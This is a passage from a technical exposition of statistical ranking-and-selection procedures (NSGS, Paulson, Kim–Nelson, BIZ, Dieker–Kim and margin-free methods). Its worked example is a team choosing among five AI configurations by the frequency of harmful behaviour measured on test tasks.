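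A large first stage can also waste runs, since every system gets at least n₀ observations. With n₀ = 100, a configuration whose scores have a standard deviation of 5 would get a hundred runs when the formula requires only about ten. But if σ is 20 for all five configurations, a first stage of 100 is better than one of 20, because hardly any configuration would need fewer than 100 runs. The ideal n₀ is somewhat below the smallest final sample size, which depends on the variances that the first stage is meant to estimate. A rough guess at σ from earlier work helps in choosing n₀. A bad guess can waste runs but doesn't affect the guarantee, which holds for any n₀ chosen in advance.

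The required sample size also grows with the number of systems, k. For fixed n₀, Jacobovic and Zuk show that h eventually grows in proportion to k^(1/(n₀−1)). With ten first-stage observations, a thousand times as many systems would eventually require 4.6 times as many observations of each. When the variances are known, the requirement grows only with the logarithm of k. Jacobovic and Zuk conjecture that the best n₀ for large k is about 2 ln k, which is 14 for a thousand systems and 23 for a hundred thousand. In their approximation, this choice removes the difference between Rinott's procedure and Dudewicz and Dalal's. For five configurations the formula gives 3, which is too small to be useful, and in their numerical work it often gave a value below the true optimum.

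### Screening before the second stage

Rinott's procedure gives a configuration its full second stage even when its first 20 runs were nearly all harmless. *Simple Procedures for Selecting the Best Simulated System* (Nelson, Swann, Goldsman and colleagues, 2001) introduces a procedure that uses the first-stage means to discard such configurations before the second stage. The procedure is called NSGS, after its four authors' initials. It splits the permitted error probability α equally between wrongly discarding the best configuration and selecting the wrong one from those that remain.

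After the first stage, the user computes for each pair of systems

Wᵢⱼ = t √((Sᵢ² + Sⱼ²)/n₀),

where t is the (1−α/2)^(1/(k−1)) quantile of the t distribution with n₀ − 1 degrees of freedom. System i survives if, for every other system j, its first-stage mean is at least

X̄ⱼ − max{0, Wᵢⱼ − δ}.

This is Gupta's subset rule adapted to unknown and unequal variances. The allowance is smaller by δ because the procedure only has to protect the best system when it leads by at least δ. If one system survives, the user selects it and stops. Otherwise, the survivors go through the second stage of Rinott's procedure, with the constant h for 1−α/2 and the original number of systems k. The user then selects by the overall means, so the first-stage observations are used for both screening and selection.

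The errors can be added because the combined procedure fails only if the screening discards the best system or Rinott's procedure would have selected a wrong system had all k gone on to the second stage. If the best system survives the screening and would have beaten all k−1 rivals, it also beats those that remain. Rinott's procedure applied to all k systems would have erred with probability at most α/2, and the probability of either error is at most α. Nelson and colleagues proved that many other screening rules and two-stage procedures can be combined in the same way.

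In the team's problem with n₀ = 20, t is about 2.76. If every sample standard deviation is 20, the allowance is 17.4 − 5 = 12.4 points, so the screening discards any configuration whose average is more than 12.4 points below the highest. With true means of 45, 38, 30, 30 and 22, it would usually discard E, discard C and D each about two times in three, and keep B about four times in five.

The stricter error limit raises h to about 3.8, so each survivor needs about 230 runs instead of 184. If only A and B survive, the team does about 520 runs in total, compared with 920 for Rinott's procedure alone. The total rises to about 730 with three survivors, 940 with four (slightly more than without screening), and 1,150 with all five. Screening saves runs if it removes at least two of the five configurations, and adds runs if they are too close together for it to do so. In Kim and Nelson's test on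 five inventory policies, screening removed three.

The error α need not be split equally. A user who expects most systems to be clearly inferior might allow more error in the screening and less in the selection, or the reverse. Wilson (2001), in *A Multiplicative Decomposition Property of the Screening-and-Selection Procedures of Nelson et al*, studied a version in which the two confidence levels multiply to give 1−α. For 95% overall confidence, each step then needs 97.47% instead of 97.5%, which hardly changes the sample sizes. Comparing the means more than once can save many more observations, because NSGS screens only once and then takes the whole second-stage sample from every surviving system.

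## Sequential elimination from Paulson to Kim and Nelson

If the team compared the means after every round of runs, it could drop a configuration as soon as the evidence against it was strong enough. Paulson (1964) published procedures of this kind in *A Sequential Procedure for Selecting the Population with the Largest Mean*, 37 years before NSGS. They give Bechhofer's guarantee for systems with a common variance, known or unknown.

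Kim and Nelson call such procedures fully sequential because they take one observation at a time from each system. They say this would be absurd in a trial of blood pressure drugs, because doctors would have to treat one patient with each drug and wait for the results before recruiting the next patients. The safety team's runs arrive one at a time anyway, as simulated observations do.

### Paulson's rule

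When the common variance σ² is known, the procedure works as follows:

1. Choose the margin δ, the confidence level 1−α and a constant λ between 0 and δ. Compute a = ln((k−1)/α) · σ²/(δ−λ).
2. In round r, take one observation from every surviving system and update its sample mean, which now covers r observations.
3. Eliminate every system whose sample mean is more than max{0, a/r − λ} below the highest.
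4. If one system is left, select it. Otherwise, go on to the next round.

Step 3 is Gupta's subset rule with an allowance that shrinks each round. Once r exceeds a/λ, the allowance is zero and the procedure selects the system with the highest sample mean, as Bechhofer's does.

Paulson recommended λ = δ/4, according to *The tradeoff between sampling and switching* (Hong and Nelson, 2005). For the team's five configurations, with σ = 20 and δ = 5, this gives λ = 1.25 and a = ln(80) × 400/3.75, or about 467. The allowance is 45.5 points after 10 rounds, 22.1 after 20, 8.1 after 50 and 3.4 after 100, and reaches zero in round 374. A configuration that is truly 25 points behind the best would typically drop out around round 18, while Bechhofer's procedure would run it 150 times.

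### The error bound

Checking the data after every round creates many more opportunities to eliminate the best system by chance, so Paulson's proof has to bound the total probability of this error across all rounds.

The procedure makes an error only if it eliminates the best system, k, which requires some rival to get ahead of k by more than the allowance. Let Pᵢ be the probability that rival i ever gets that far ahead. The probability of an error is then at most P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₖ₋₁, however these events depend on each other. Keeping each Pᵢ at or below α/(k−1), which is 1.25% for the team, therefore keeps the probability of an error at or below α.

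Multiplying the elimination rule by r turns the sample means into sums. Rival i can eliminate k only if the sum over all rounds so far of

(observation from i) − (observation from k) + λ

exceeds a. This sum is a random walk. Each round adds a normal step with variance 2σ² and mean μᵢ − μₖ + λ, which in the preference zone is at most −(δ−λ). The walk therefore drifts downwards, and it can climb to a only through a long run of luck.

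For a walk that starts at 0 and whose steps are normal with mean −m and variance v, the probability of ever rising above a is at most exp(−2ma/v). This follows from considering a gambler whose fortune is exp(2mx/v) when the walk is at x. The fortune starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by a random factor with mean 1, so the game is fair. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying one's fortune by at least C is at most 1/C. If the walk rises above a, the fortune has grown by a factor of more than exp(2ma/v).

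With m = δ−λ and v = 2σ², the bound becomes

Pᵢ ≤ exp(−(δ−λ)a/σ²).

Setting the right-hand side to α/(k−1) and solving for a gives the formula in step 1. Because the bound covers all rounds at once, the team can check the averages as often as it likes.

### Brownian motion in a triangle

For any two systems i and j, D(r) is the sum of the differences between their observations over the first r rounds. Under Paulson's rule, neither system eliminates the other as long as D(r) stays between −(a − λr) and a − λr. Plotted against r, these limits are straight lines that start at −a and a and meet at r = a/λ, forming a triangle with the vertical axis.

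Pichitlamken, Nelson and Hong (2006), in *A sequential procedure for neighborhood selection-of-the-best in optimization via simulation*, describe three ways the comparison of i and j can end. If D(r) falls through the lower line, the procedure eliminates i, and if it rises through the upper line, the procedure eliminates j. If D(r) is still inside the triangle when the triangle ends, the procedure keeps the system with the higher sample mean. The slope λ makes the region finite. With λ = 0 the lines would be parallel, as in the sequential test that Abraham Wald published in 1945, and the team could end up sampling two nearly equal configurations for a very long time.

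For normal data, D(r) changes in each round by an independent normal amount with mean μᵢ − μⱼ and variance σᵢⱼ², the variance of a single paired difference. Brownian motion with drift is the continuous version of this process. Over any time t, it changes by a normal amount with mean (μᵢ − μⱼ)t and variance σᵢⱼ²t, independently of its past. So D(1), D(2), ... have the same joint distribution as this Brownian motion observed once per round. This is useful because probabilists have worked out the probability that Brownian motion crosses a boundary, for many kinds of boundary, while the same calculations are messy for a walk in discrete steps.

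One discrepancy remains, because a Brownian motion can cross a line and return between two rounds without being observed. Kim and Nelson cite a result by Jennison, Johnstone and Turnbull that, under very general conditions, these missed crossings do not raise the probability of a wrong decision. A symmetry argument explains why. Suppose that system i is better, so the drift is upwards. Missing a crossing of the upper line causes a wrong decision if the path later leaves through the lower line. The mirror image of that path crosses the lower line unobserved and later leaves through the upper line, so missing that crossing corrects a wrong decision. The mirror image is more probable under upward drift because it ends higher, so missed crossings correct wrong decisions more often than they cause them.

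### Fabian's bound

The exponential bound counts every path that ever falls below the lower line, including paths that have already left the triangle through the upper line. By then the procedure has eliminated the inferior system, so a later fall does no harm. Fabian (1974), in *Note on Anderson's Sequential Procedures with Triangular Boundary*, gave simple expressions for the probability of a correct decision at certain slopes, and noted that they improve the bounds for Paulson's procedures. The slopes are λ = δ/(2b), where b is a positive whole number. For b = 1, which means λ = δ/2, a Brownian motion with drift δ leaves through the wrong side with probability

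½ exp(−δa/σᵢⱼ²).

At this slope, the exponential bound is the same expression without the ½.

The factor of exactly one half comes from comparing two sets of paths. Suppose a path leaves through the upper line at height y. To reach the continuation of the lower line, it must then fall by 2y relative to that line, against a relative drift of δ/2, which has probability exp(−2δy/σᵢⱼ²). With a drift of δ, leaving at the same moment through the lower line, at height −y, is less likely than leaving at height y by the same factor. So a path is just as likely to leave at the top and later reach the continuation of the lower line as to leave at the bottom directly. The exponential bound includes both possibilities, but only leaving at the bottom is an error, so the error probability is half the bound.

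In the formula for a, ln((k−1)/α) becomes ln((k−1)/(2α)). For the team, with λ = 2.5 and a known σ of 20, a falls from 701 to 590 and the last possible round from 281 to 237. At Paulson's recommended slope of δ/4, a falls by only about 3%, because Fabian's formula then subtracts only ½ exp(−2δa/σᵢⱼ²) from the exponential bound.

Hong and Nelson tried both bounds in their own sequential procedure, using δ/4 with Paulson's and δ/2 with Fabian's. With two systems exactly δ apart and a target PCS of 95%, the procedure achieved 97.4% with Paulson's bound and 96.5% with Fabian's. In 1988 and 1991, Hartmann had used a Brownian-motion bound to improve Paulson's procedures, but still assumed a common variance.

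### The Kim–Nelson procedure

Kim and Nelson (2001), in *A fully sequential procedure for indifference-zone selection in simulation*, extended this work to variances that are unknown and differ between systems. Their procedure, known as KN, has four steps:

1. Choose the margin δ, the confidence level 1−α and the first-stage sample size n₀, which must be at least 2. Compute η = ½[(2α/(k−1))^(−2/(n₀−1)) − 1] and h² = 2η(n₀−1).
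2. Take n₀ observations from each system. For every pair of systems i and j, subtract the first observation of j from the first of i, the second from the second, and so on, and compute the sample variance Sᵢⱼ² of the n₀ differences. Set r = n₀.
3. Keep system i only if X̄ᵢ(r) ≥ X̄ⱼ(r) − Wᵢⱼ(r) for every other surviving system j, where X̄ᵢ(r) is the mean of the first r observations and Wᵢⱼ(r) = max{0, (δ/(2r)) · (h²Sᵢⱼ²/δ² − r)}.
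4. If one system is left, select it. Otherwise, take one more observation from each survivor, increase r by 1 and return to step 3.

Multiplying Wᵢⱼ(r) by r gives h²Sᵢⱼ²/(2δ) − (δ/2)r, so each pair has its own triangle with slope δ/2. The triangle starts at a height of h²Sᵢⱼ²/(2δ) on either side of zero and ends at r = h²Sᵢⱼ²/δ². The more the difference between two systems' scores varies, the larger their triangle. Step 3 therefore compares each system with every survivor and not just with the leader, because a system may trail the leader by less than the allowance for that pair but trail the runner-up by more than the smaller allowance for that pair.

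Users can compute the constant h² on a pocket calculator, without the tables or numerical integrals that Bechhofer's and Rinott's procedures need. It has a different role from the h in those procedures, so the constants are not interchangeable. KN estimates the variances from the first n₀ observations and never updates the estimates, for the same reason as in Stein's procedure.

### Why KN selects correctly

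Pichitlamken and colleagues prove the guarantee for a procedure that can reuse observations from earlier comparisons and that becomes KN when every system starts with the same number of observations. For KN, the proof starts as Paulson's does. An error occurs only if some rival i eliminates the best system k, so its probability is at most the sum of the error probabilities for the k−1 separate pairs.

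For one pair, conditioning on the sample variance Sᵢₖ² fixes the triangle. Because the sample mean and variance are independent, as in Stein's procedure, the summed difference from round n₀ onwards behaves as if the triangle had been drawn before the experiment. Its values match those of a Brownian motion observed once per round, and observing it only at those times does not raise the probability of a wrong exit. Replacing the true lead μₖ − μᵢ with δ does not lower that probability, since a weaker upward drift makes a wrong exit more likely.

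Fabian's formula now applies with a = h²Sᵢₖ²/(2δ), which equals η(n₀−1)Sᵢₖ²/δ. The probability that i eliminates k, given the sample variance, is at most

½ exp(−η(n₀−1)Sᵢₖ²/σᵢₖ²).

The margin has cancelled. The unknown variance is still there, but only in the ratio (n₀−1)Sᵢₖ²/σᵢₖ², which has a chi-squared distribution with n₀−1 degrees of freedom whatever σᵢₖ² is. For such a variable Q, the average of exp(−ηQ) is (1+2η)^(−(n₀−1)/2). Averaging over the possible sample variances therefore gives

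P(i eliminates k) ≤ ½(1+2η)^(−(n₀−1)/2) = α/(k−1).

The last equality holds because step 1 defines η to satisfy it. Summing the error probabilities over the k−1 pairs gives a total of at most α.

Setting the slope with b = 1 simplifies this calculation, because Fabian's formula then has one exponential term and the solution for η is the formula in step 1. Pichitlamken and colleagues recommend this choice. For larger b, the formula has several exponential terms and the user has to solve for η numerically.

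This proof covers the preference zone, where the best system leads by at least δ. It does not show whether KN also guarantees a system within δ of the best when the lead is smaller.

### Sharing test items between systems

Bechhofer's and Rinott's proofs require independent systems, so each of the team's runs had to draw its own task. With KN, the team can give all five configurations the same task in each round, which will usually save runs.

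Some tasks invite harmful behaviour from any configuration and others hardly ever do. If A and B receive different tasks, part of the difference between their scores reflects the tasks. If they receive the same task, much of that part disappears. Kim and Nelson express this through the formula

Var(Xᵢ − Xⱼ) = Var(Xᵢ) + Var(Xⱼ) − 2 Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ).

When a shared task makes the two scores rise and fall together, their covariance is positive, which reduces the variance of their difference. In simulation, testing systems under the same random conditions is called using common random numbers. The user starts the random number generator at the same point for every system so that, for example, all the inventory policies face the same sequence of customer demands.

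Each configuration's scores have a variance of 400, so with separate tasks the difference between two scores has a variance of 800. If shared tasks produced a correlation of 0.5, the covariance would be 200 and the variance of the difference would be 400, which would make every triangle half as high and half as long.

The user doesn't need to know the correlation, because Sᵢⱼ² is computed from the paired differences and already includes its effect. The k−1 comparisons can also be dependent, since the sum of their error probabilities is a valid bound even then. If the covariance were negative, the team would need more runs but would keep its guarantee. Two-stage procedures have more trouble with shared inputs. In 1995, Nelson and Matejcik adapted Rinott's procedure to shared inputs by assuming that the differences between all pairs of systems have the same variance. Kim and Nelson mention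 that this version tolerates departures from the assumption.

If the systems are independent, the proof can use a product of probabilities instead of a sum, as in Hong and Nelson's own procedures. The permitted error for each of the team's pairs would then rise from 1.25% to 1.27%, and the last possible round would come two rounds earlier, so allowing shared inputs makes KN only slightly more conservative.

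The paired differences must still be independent across rounds, so the team must draw a new task for every round. It must also keep a record of the tasks. Pichitlamken and colleagues note that a system that joins late would have to process the inputs the others have already received, which is difficult in practice.

### The running example

With k = 5, α = 0.05 and n₀ = 20, 2α/(k−1) is 0.025 and the exponent is −2/19, so η is about 0.237 and h² is about 9.02. Suppose the team uses separate tasks and every estimated paired variance equals its true value of 800. Each triangle then ends at 9.02 × 800/25, about 288.5 rounds. In round 289 all the allowances are zero, so at most one configuration can remain.

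The first-stage sample size affects this limit as follows.

| First-stage runs (n₀) | h² | Last possible round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.43 | 366 |
| 20 | 9.02 | 289 |
| 100 | 7.66 | 246 |
| no limit | 7.38 | 237 |

The bottom row agrees with the result for a known variance and Fabian's bound. A first stage of 100 runs would shorten the triangles, but it would be a poor choice for the team because most configurations can be eliminated well before round 100.

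KN's limit of 289 rounds is almost twice Bechhofer's 150 runs because KN is allowed to stop early. It seldom needs that many rounds when the leader is at least δ ahead. In round r the allowance is 721/r − 2.5 points, so a configuration truly g points behind the leader tends to drop out around round 721/(g + 2.5).

| True gap to the leader (points) | Typical round of elimination |
|---|---|
| 25 | 26 |
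| 15 | 41 |
| 7 | 76 |
| 5 | 96 |

Even when two configurations differ by exactly 5 points, their comparison ends by round 150 at least 88% of the time. If their means are equal, it takes longer, but the allowance is below 0.4 points by round 250, and at least 83% of such comparisons end by then.

The next table shows an invented run in which the configurations' true means are 45, 38, 30, 30 and 22. It lists the sample means after the first stage and in each round that eliminates a configuration.

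| Round | Allowance | A | B | C | D | E | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33.6 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 27.4 | 33.8 | 20.9 | none |
| 30 | 21.5 | 43.8 | 41.0 | 28.8 | 33.1 | 21.6 | E |
| 39 | 16.0 | 44.4 | 40.2 | 28.2 | 32.5 | – | C |
| 52 | 11.4 | 44.1 | 39.6 | – | 32.6 | – | D |
| 88 | 5.7 | 44.6 | 38.8 | – | – | – | B |

After the first stage B is ahead of A, but the allowance is too wide to eliminate any system, even E at 22 points behind. By round 30 the allowance has fallen to 21.5 points and E trails A by 22.2, so the team stops running E. It drops C in round 39 and D in round 52, although their true means are equal. The team then runs only A and B for another 36 rounds, until A's lead of 5.8 points exceeds the allowance.

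The team has run A and B 88 times each, D 52 times, C 39 times and E 30 times, or 297 runs in total. Bechhofer's procedure would have taken 750 runs with σ known, Rinott's about 920, and NSGS probably between 520 and 730.

### The inventory experiment

Kim and Nelson compared KN with NSGS on a standard test problem, a simulated warehouse with five ordering policies. Each policy has two numbers, s and S. When the stock falls below s, the manager orders enough to bring it up to S. The best policy has the lowest expected monthly cost over the first 30 months, which can be calculated exactly for this simple model. Kim and Nelson set the margin at $1,000, the confidence level at 95% and n₀ at 10, and ran each procedure once. Costs in the table are in thousands of dollars a month.

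| Policy | s | S | True expected cost | Observations, NSGS | Observations, KN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 114.18 | 209 | 98 |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | 112.74 | 349 | 98 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 130.55 | 10 | 16 |
| 4 | 40 | 100 | 130.70 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 60 | 100 | 147.38 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | | | 588 | 232 |

Both procedures selected policy 2, the cheapest. Its true lead over policy 1 is $1,434, so this case is in the preference zone. NSGS discarded policies 3, 4 and 5 after the first stage. KN needed six more observations to discard policy 3, because a procedure that checks the data repeatedly needs a stricter criterion at each check. KN made up for this when comparing the last two policies. It stopped after 98 observations of each, while NSGS had fixed their sample sizes at 209 and 349 from the variances alone.

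When KN stopped, the sample means of policies 1 and 2 differed by only $662, less than the margin. This can happen because the rule's allowance falls below δ in the later part of every triangle. So the lead a user sees at the end of a KN run can be smaller than the lead assumed in the guarantee.

Because the result of a single run could be due to luck, Hong and Nelson repeated the experiment 1,000 times with the same margin, confidence level and first stage. KN took 235.7 observations on average and selected the right policy 99.8% of the time, so the total of 232 was typical. Rinott's procedure took 1,033.1 observations on average and selected the right policy every time. They did not include NSGS, so its figure of 588 observations comes from only one run.

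They also tested ten normal systems with equal variances, n₀ = 10 and a target of 95%. In the slippage configuration, which has no weak systems to eliminate early, KN took 977 observations on average and Rinott's procedure took 1,845, so KN saved nearly half. When the means were evenly spaced, each δ above the next, KN could eliminate the weaker systems early and needed only 427. Rinott's total did not change, so the saving rose to more than three quarters. Kim and Nelson report that KN has worked well with as many as 500 systems.

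The number of observations doesn't account for the computing time spent switching between systems. After the first stage, KN switches systems for almost every observation, and on a single computer each switch may involve saving the state of one simulation and loading another. In the repeated inventory experiment, KN made 190.7 switches on average and Rinott's procedure made 10. If a switch takes as long as ten observations, KN's total computing time is equivalent to 2,143 observations and Rinott's to 1,133. The two procedures take equal time when a switch takes as long as about 4.4 observations.

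Running the systems in parallel on separate processors avoids the switching, but the processors must then exchange results after every round, and Kim and Nelson warn that this loses much of the benefit. Switching is a minor concern for the safety team if changing a configuration only means loading different instructions and tools. The team may still lose time in each round waiting for the slowest run to finish.

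## Why the procedures oversample and how later designs save samples

KN takes far fewer runs than Bechhofer's or Rinott's procedure, but it still takes more than its guarantee requires. With true means of 45, 38, 30, 30 and 22 and a first stage of 20 runs, it selects configuration A at least 99.7% of the time, though the team asked for only 95%. Statisticians call this conservatism, and it uses runs that the user would rather have saved.

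Simulation studies show similar gaps. The table gives results for a guaranteed PCS of 95% from Hong's *Fully Sequential Indifference-Zone Selection Procedures with Variance-Dependent Sampling* (2006) and from Fan and colleagues. KN++ is a version of KN that re-estimates the variances as sampling continues.

| Procedure | Systems | True means | Measured PCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong's, variances known | 2 | exactly δ apart | 95.3% to 95.4% |
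| Hong's, variances estimated | 2 | exactly δ apart | 95.6% to 96.1% |
| Hong's, both versions | 10 | each δ above the next | at least 99% |
| KN | 8 job-shop designs | spread out | 99.4% |
| KN++ | 20 to 500 | each δ above the next | about 99% or more |

With 500 systems, KN++ still selected the best one 97% of the time when the margin was twice the best system's true lead, a case the guarantee does not cover.

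### Where the extra observations come from

Wang and Kim (2013), in *Reducing the Conservativeness of Fully Sequential Indifference-Zone Procedures*, measured how many observations each of three sources of oversampling adds. Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier (2015), in *Asymptotic Validity of the Bayes-Inspired Indifference Zone Procedure*, report from these results that designing for the slippage configuration usually adds the most, followed by summing pairwise errors and then treating discrete sampling as continuous. Estimating the variances also takes extra observations.

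KN sizes every triangle for a rival exactly δ behind the best system. If σ is known, such a rival has a 1-in-80 chance of wrongly eliminating A in the team's problem. For a rival g points behind, the exponential bound from Paulson's proof limits that chance to 40^−(2g/δ−1), or 1 in 64,000 at 10 points. The triangle is therefore much larger than needed for that rival. Fan and Hong (2014), in *A Frequentist Selection-of-the-Best Procedure Without Indifference Zone*, point out that users choose the margin with the top two systems in mind, but the procedure applies it to every pair. With hundreds of systems, most pairs include a system that is far behind. Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier regard this oversampling as fundamental to the formulation, since the guarantee must also hold in the slippage configuration.

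The next source of oversampling is the Bonferroni inequality, which KN's proof uses to bound the probability of a wrong selection by the sum of the error probabilities of the separate pairs. The sum counts an outcome twice if two rivals would both have beaten A, and it counts a rival's win over A even if another configuration had already eliminated that rival. The effect is small for a few systems and grows with k. If Bechhofer's procedure used the Bonferroni inequality in place of the exact integral, it would need 161 runs per configuration rather than 150 with five configurations, and 346 rather than 297 with a hundred.

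The loss is larger in sequential procedures. Dieker and Kim (2021), in *Efficient Fully Sequential Indifference-Zone Procedures Using Properties of Multidimensional Brownian Motion*, tested a procedure that avoids the inequality, using up to 8,192 systems with known, equal variances. When k was large, the procedure took less than a third as many observations per system as KN.

Estimating the variances also increases the number of observations, but for a different reason. KN uses a larger constant because the first stage may underestimate a variance, and this adds observations without necessarily raising the PCS. Hong ran KN in the slippage configuration with known variances and then with variances estimated from ten observations. The average total rose from 590 to 788 for two systems and from 6,098 to 10,232 for ten. The increase grows with k because each pair's share of the permitted error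 shrinks, which leaves less room for a bad variance estimate. KN++ reduces the increase by updating its variance estimates, but its guarantee is then proved only asymptotically.

Finally, the proofs treat the summed differences as a continuous path that stops exactly on a boundary line. Real sums move in jumps and usually land beyond the line, so the evidence is then a little stronger than the proof assumes. The first row of the table isolates this effect because Hong's procedure compares two systems exactly δ apart with known variances, so there are no weaker rivals, no errors to add up and no variance to estimate. Its PCS exceeded 95% by less than half a percentage point, which is within the sampling error of 1,000 repetitions. The excess is greater when δ is large relative to σ, because a few big steps decide the comparison.

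### Running the noisier systems more often

KN can also waste runs when the variances differ, because each round includes one run of every surviving configuration. A fixed-sample design for two systems avoids this by sampling in proportion to the standard deviations, and Hong made the same allocation possible in a sequential procedure by changing how the procedure measures time. After m runs of A and n runs of B, let

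t = 1 / (σ_A²/m + σ_B²/n) and Z = t(X̄_A − X̄_B).

Here t is the precision (one over the variance) of the difference between the sample means. Hong proved that Z behaves like a Brownian motion with drift μ_A − μ_B and unit variance, observed at time t. The triangle from KN therefore still works when A and B have had different numbers of runs. Suppose A has a standard deviation of 10 and B one of 40. If the team divides 100 runs equally, t reaches 0.029. With 20 runs of A and 80 of B, t reaches 0.040, so the same 100 runs take the comparison 36% further.

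Hong's rule gives the next run to the surviving system with the lowest nᵢ/Sᵢ, where nᵢ is its number of runs so far. As in Rinott's procedure, the rule may use the variances but not the sample means.

The rule saved no observations when the variances were equal. With two systems whose standard deviations were 1 and 10, it saved 38% to 41% of the observations. With ten systems and unequal variances, it saved 3% to 15%. These savings were smallest when the means were spread out and the worst systems were the noisiest, because the rule then gave many observations to systems that would soon be eliminated anyway.

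The procedure also requires independent systems, so the team could not benefit from giving all configurations the same tasks. Hong compared the two approaches on eight designs for a job shop, a small factory in which jobs queue at several work stations. The variance of the existing design was more than 3,000 times that of the best. On average, KN took 602 observations, KN with shared random inputs took 568, and Hong's procedure took 469. Sharing inputs helped little because one very noisy design dominated the variance of the differences. It would help more if the variances were similar.

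Hong proved the full guarantee for known variances. A proof also exists for estimated variances, but it uses a larger constant than the one Hong recommends. The estimated boundary shifts as the two sample sizes change, so the proof replaces it with a smaller, fixed triangle that always fits inside it. Hong conjectured that the recommended constant is enough, and the second row of the table supports this.

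### One set of probabilities for all the survivors

Frazier (2014), in *A Fully Sequential Elimination Procedure for Indifference-Zone Ranking and Selection*, dispensed with the sum of pairwise errors. The procedure is called BIZ, for "Bayes-inspired indifference zone". It calculates as though each system were equally likely to be the best at the start, and the best led all the others by exactly δ. If all systems have the same known variance σ², Bayes' rule gives the probability that system i is the best after r rounds:

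qᵢ = exp(δrX̄ᵢ/σ²) / Σⱼ exp(δrX̄ⱼ/σ²),

where the sum runs over the surviving systems. The procedure then works as follows:

1. Set P = 1−α and c = 1 − (1−α)^(1/(k−1)).
2. Take one observation from every surviving system and compute the probabilities qᵢ.
3. If the largest qᵢ is at least P, select that system and stop.
4. If the smallest qᵢ is at most c, eliminate that system, replace P with P/(1−qᵢ), recompute the probabilities for the remaining systems and return to step 3. Otherwise, return to step 2.

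Step 4 tracks how much of the permitted error has been used. If the procedure eliminates a system that has probability q of being the best, the best system remains with probability 1−q. To select the best system with overall probability P, the procedure must then choose correctly among the remaining systems with probability P/(1−q). A clearly inferior system has a very small q, so eliminating it uses almost none of the permitted error. KN, by contrast, reserves an equal share of the error for every rival.

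For the team, c is 1.27%. The next table applies BIZ to the sample means after round 20 of the invented KN run, assuming σ is known.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 41.7 | 42.9 | 27.4 | 33.8 | 20.9 |
| Probability of being the best | 39.6% | 53.5% | 1.1% | 5.5% | 0.2% |

BIZ eliminates E and then C, and P rises from 95% to 96.3%. KN had eliminated nothing at this point. By round 52, D is also gone and A's probability is 94.9%. The rule requires about 97%, so BIZ would probably stop within a few more rounds, while KN continued to round 88. Part of the difference is because KN had to estimate σ. BIZ also has most of its 5% error probability left for the last comparison, where KN allows only 1.25%. Once two systems remain, BIZ is Wald's test with parallel limits, which tends to finish early when the lead is at least δ, but not when the means are nearly equal.

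The Bayesian assumptions are used only to construct the rule. Frazier proved that the usual guarantee holds for every set of means in the preference zone. The bound is tight in continuous time, where the lowest PCS in the preference zone is exactly 1−α, and almost tight in discrete time.

The proof requires normal data and known variances that are either equal or related by whole-number multiples. Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier extended the result to any known, finite variances and to non-normal data, but only in the limit as δ and the gaps between the means shrink together. The guarantee can fail for a margin of ordinary size. In a test they constructed with 100 systems in the slippage configuration, the best system's variance was 100 times that of the others. BIZ's probability of selecting the best system fell below the 90% target for some margins, both with known variances and with variances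 estimated from 15 observations. When the variances were estimated, a larger first stage usually corrected the shortfall, and Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier recommend 100 observations. No proof covers estimated variances, which the safety team would have to use.

### Elimination when a path leaves a sphere

Another way to avoid the Bonferroni inequality is to follow all the systems as a single moving point. For the team's five configurations, subtracting the average of the five total scores so far from each total gives the coordinates of a point that starts at the origin. If A is the best configuration, the point tends to drift in A's direction, while noise pushes it in every direction.

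The procedures of Dieker and Kim surround the origin with a sphere. When the point reaches the sphere, they eliminate the configuration with the lowest total. They then repeat the check for the remaining configurations with a new radius, and take more observations only when the point is inside the sphere.

The sphere is useful because the point where a Brownian motion with drift leaves it follows a known distribution, the von Mises, which is densest in the direction of the drift. The procedure eliminates the best system first only if that system's coordinate is the lowest at the exit point, and the probability of this accounts for all the rivals at once. No comparable formula exists for the many-sided region that KN's pairwise limits create, so KN adds up the pairwise errors.

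The formula applies only to a path that starts at the centre, but after the first elimination, each stage starts where the previous one ended. Restarting from the centre would make the formula apply again but throw away all the earlier data. Dieker and Kim instead simulated how often the best of 1,000 systems was eliminated at each stage, fitted a smooth curve to the results and used it to adjust the radii. They describe the procedures as heuristic and leave open the problem of controlling the error over all the stages.

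In experiments with 2 to 8,192 systems, the measured PCS was close to or above the promised 90%. When the variances were unknown and unequal, the procedure took up to 30% fewer observations than BIZ in the slippage configuration. With the means spread out, it took up to 63% fewer when the worst systems were the noisiest, but slightly more when they were the least noisy.

An earlier version shows how a heuristic can fail. In 2011, Kim and Dieker used groups of three systems and a circle. Dieker and Kim (2012), in *Selecting the Best by Comparing Simulated Systems in a Group of Three*, replaced the circle with an ellipse to allow for unequal variances. With 25 systems whose means were spread out, the new procedure selected the best 99.9% of the time, against a target of 95%. In the slippage configuration, when the best system had the lowest variance, the PCS was 93.5% for ten systems and 87.4%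 for 25. The procedure missed the target there even though the tests gave it information about the best system that no user would have.

### Doing without a margin

The margin-free procedures of Fan and colleagues use the fact that a random walk with drift eventually outruns one without. If two systems have equal means, the sum of the differences between their observations has no drift. By the law of the iterated logarithm, its swings over a long time t grow no faster than a multiple of √(t ln ln t). If the means differ, the sum grows in proportion to t. Fan and colleagues place the limits between these two rates, for example at

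±√([C + ln(t+1)](t+1)).

Here t is the number of rounds divided by the estimated variance of a paired difference, and the procedure scales the sum in the same way. If the sum has any drift, it eventually crosses one of the limits, and the procedure then eliminates the system that is behind. Without drift, the sum will probably stay between the limits forever.

The constant C controls the risk of an error. Any lead makes the better system less likely to lose than it would be in a tie. Choosing C so that the probability of crossing a given limit in a tie is α/(k−1) therefore covers every possible lead, without using δ. For small α, C is approximately 2 ln((k−1)/(2α)), which is 7.38 for the team.

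For normal data with all means different, Fan and colleagues proved that the procedure eventually stops and selects the best system with probability at least 1−α, however small its lead. The result also holds when systems share tasks. This version finds C numerically to account for error in the first-stage variances. A simpler version uses the approximate C and keeps updating the variances, but its guarantee is proved only in the limit as α approaches zero. A user who runs out of time can stop early and keep all the surviving systems, which include the best one with probability at least 1−α.

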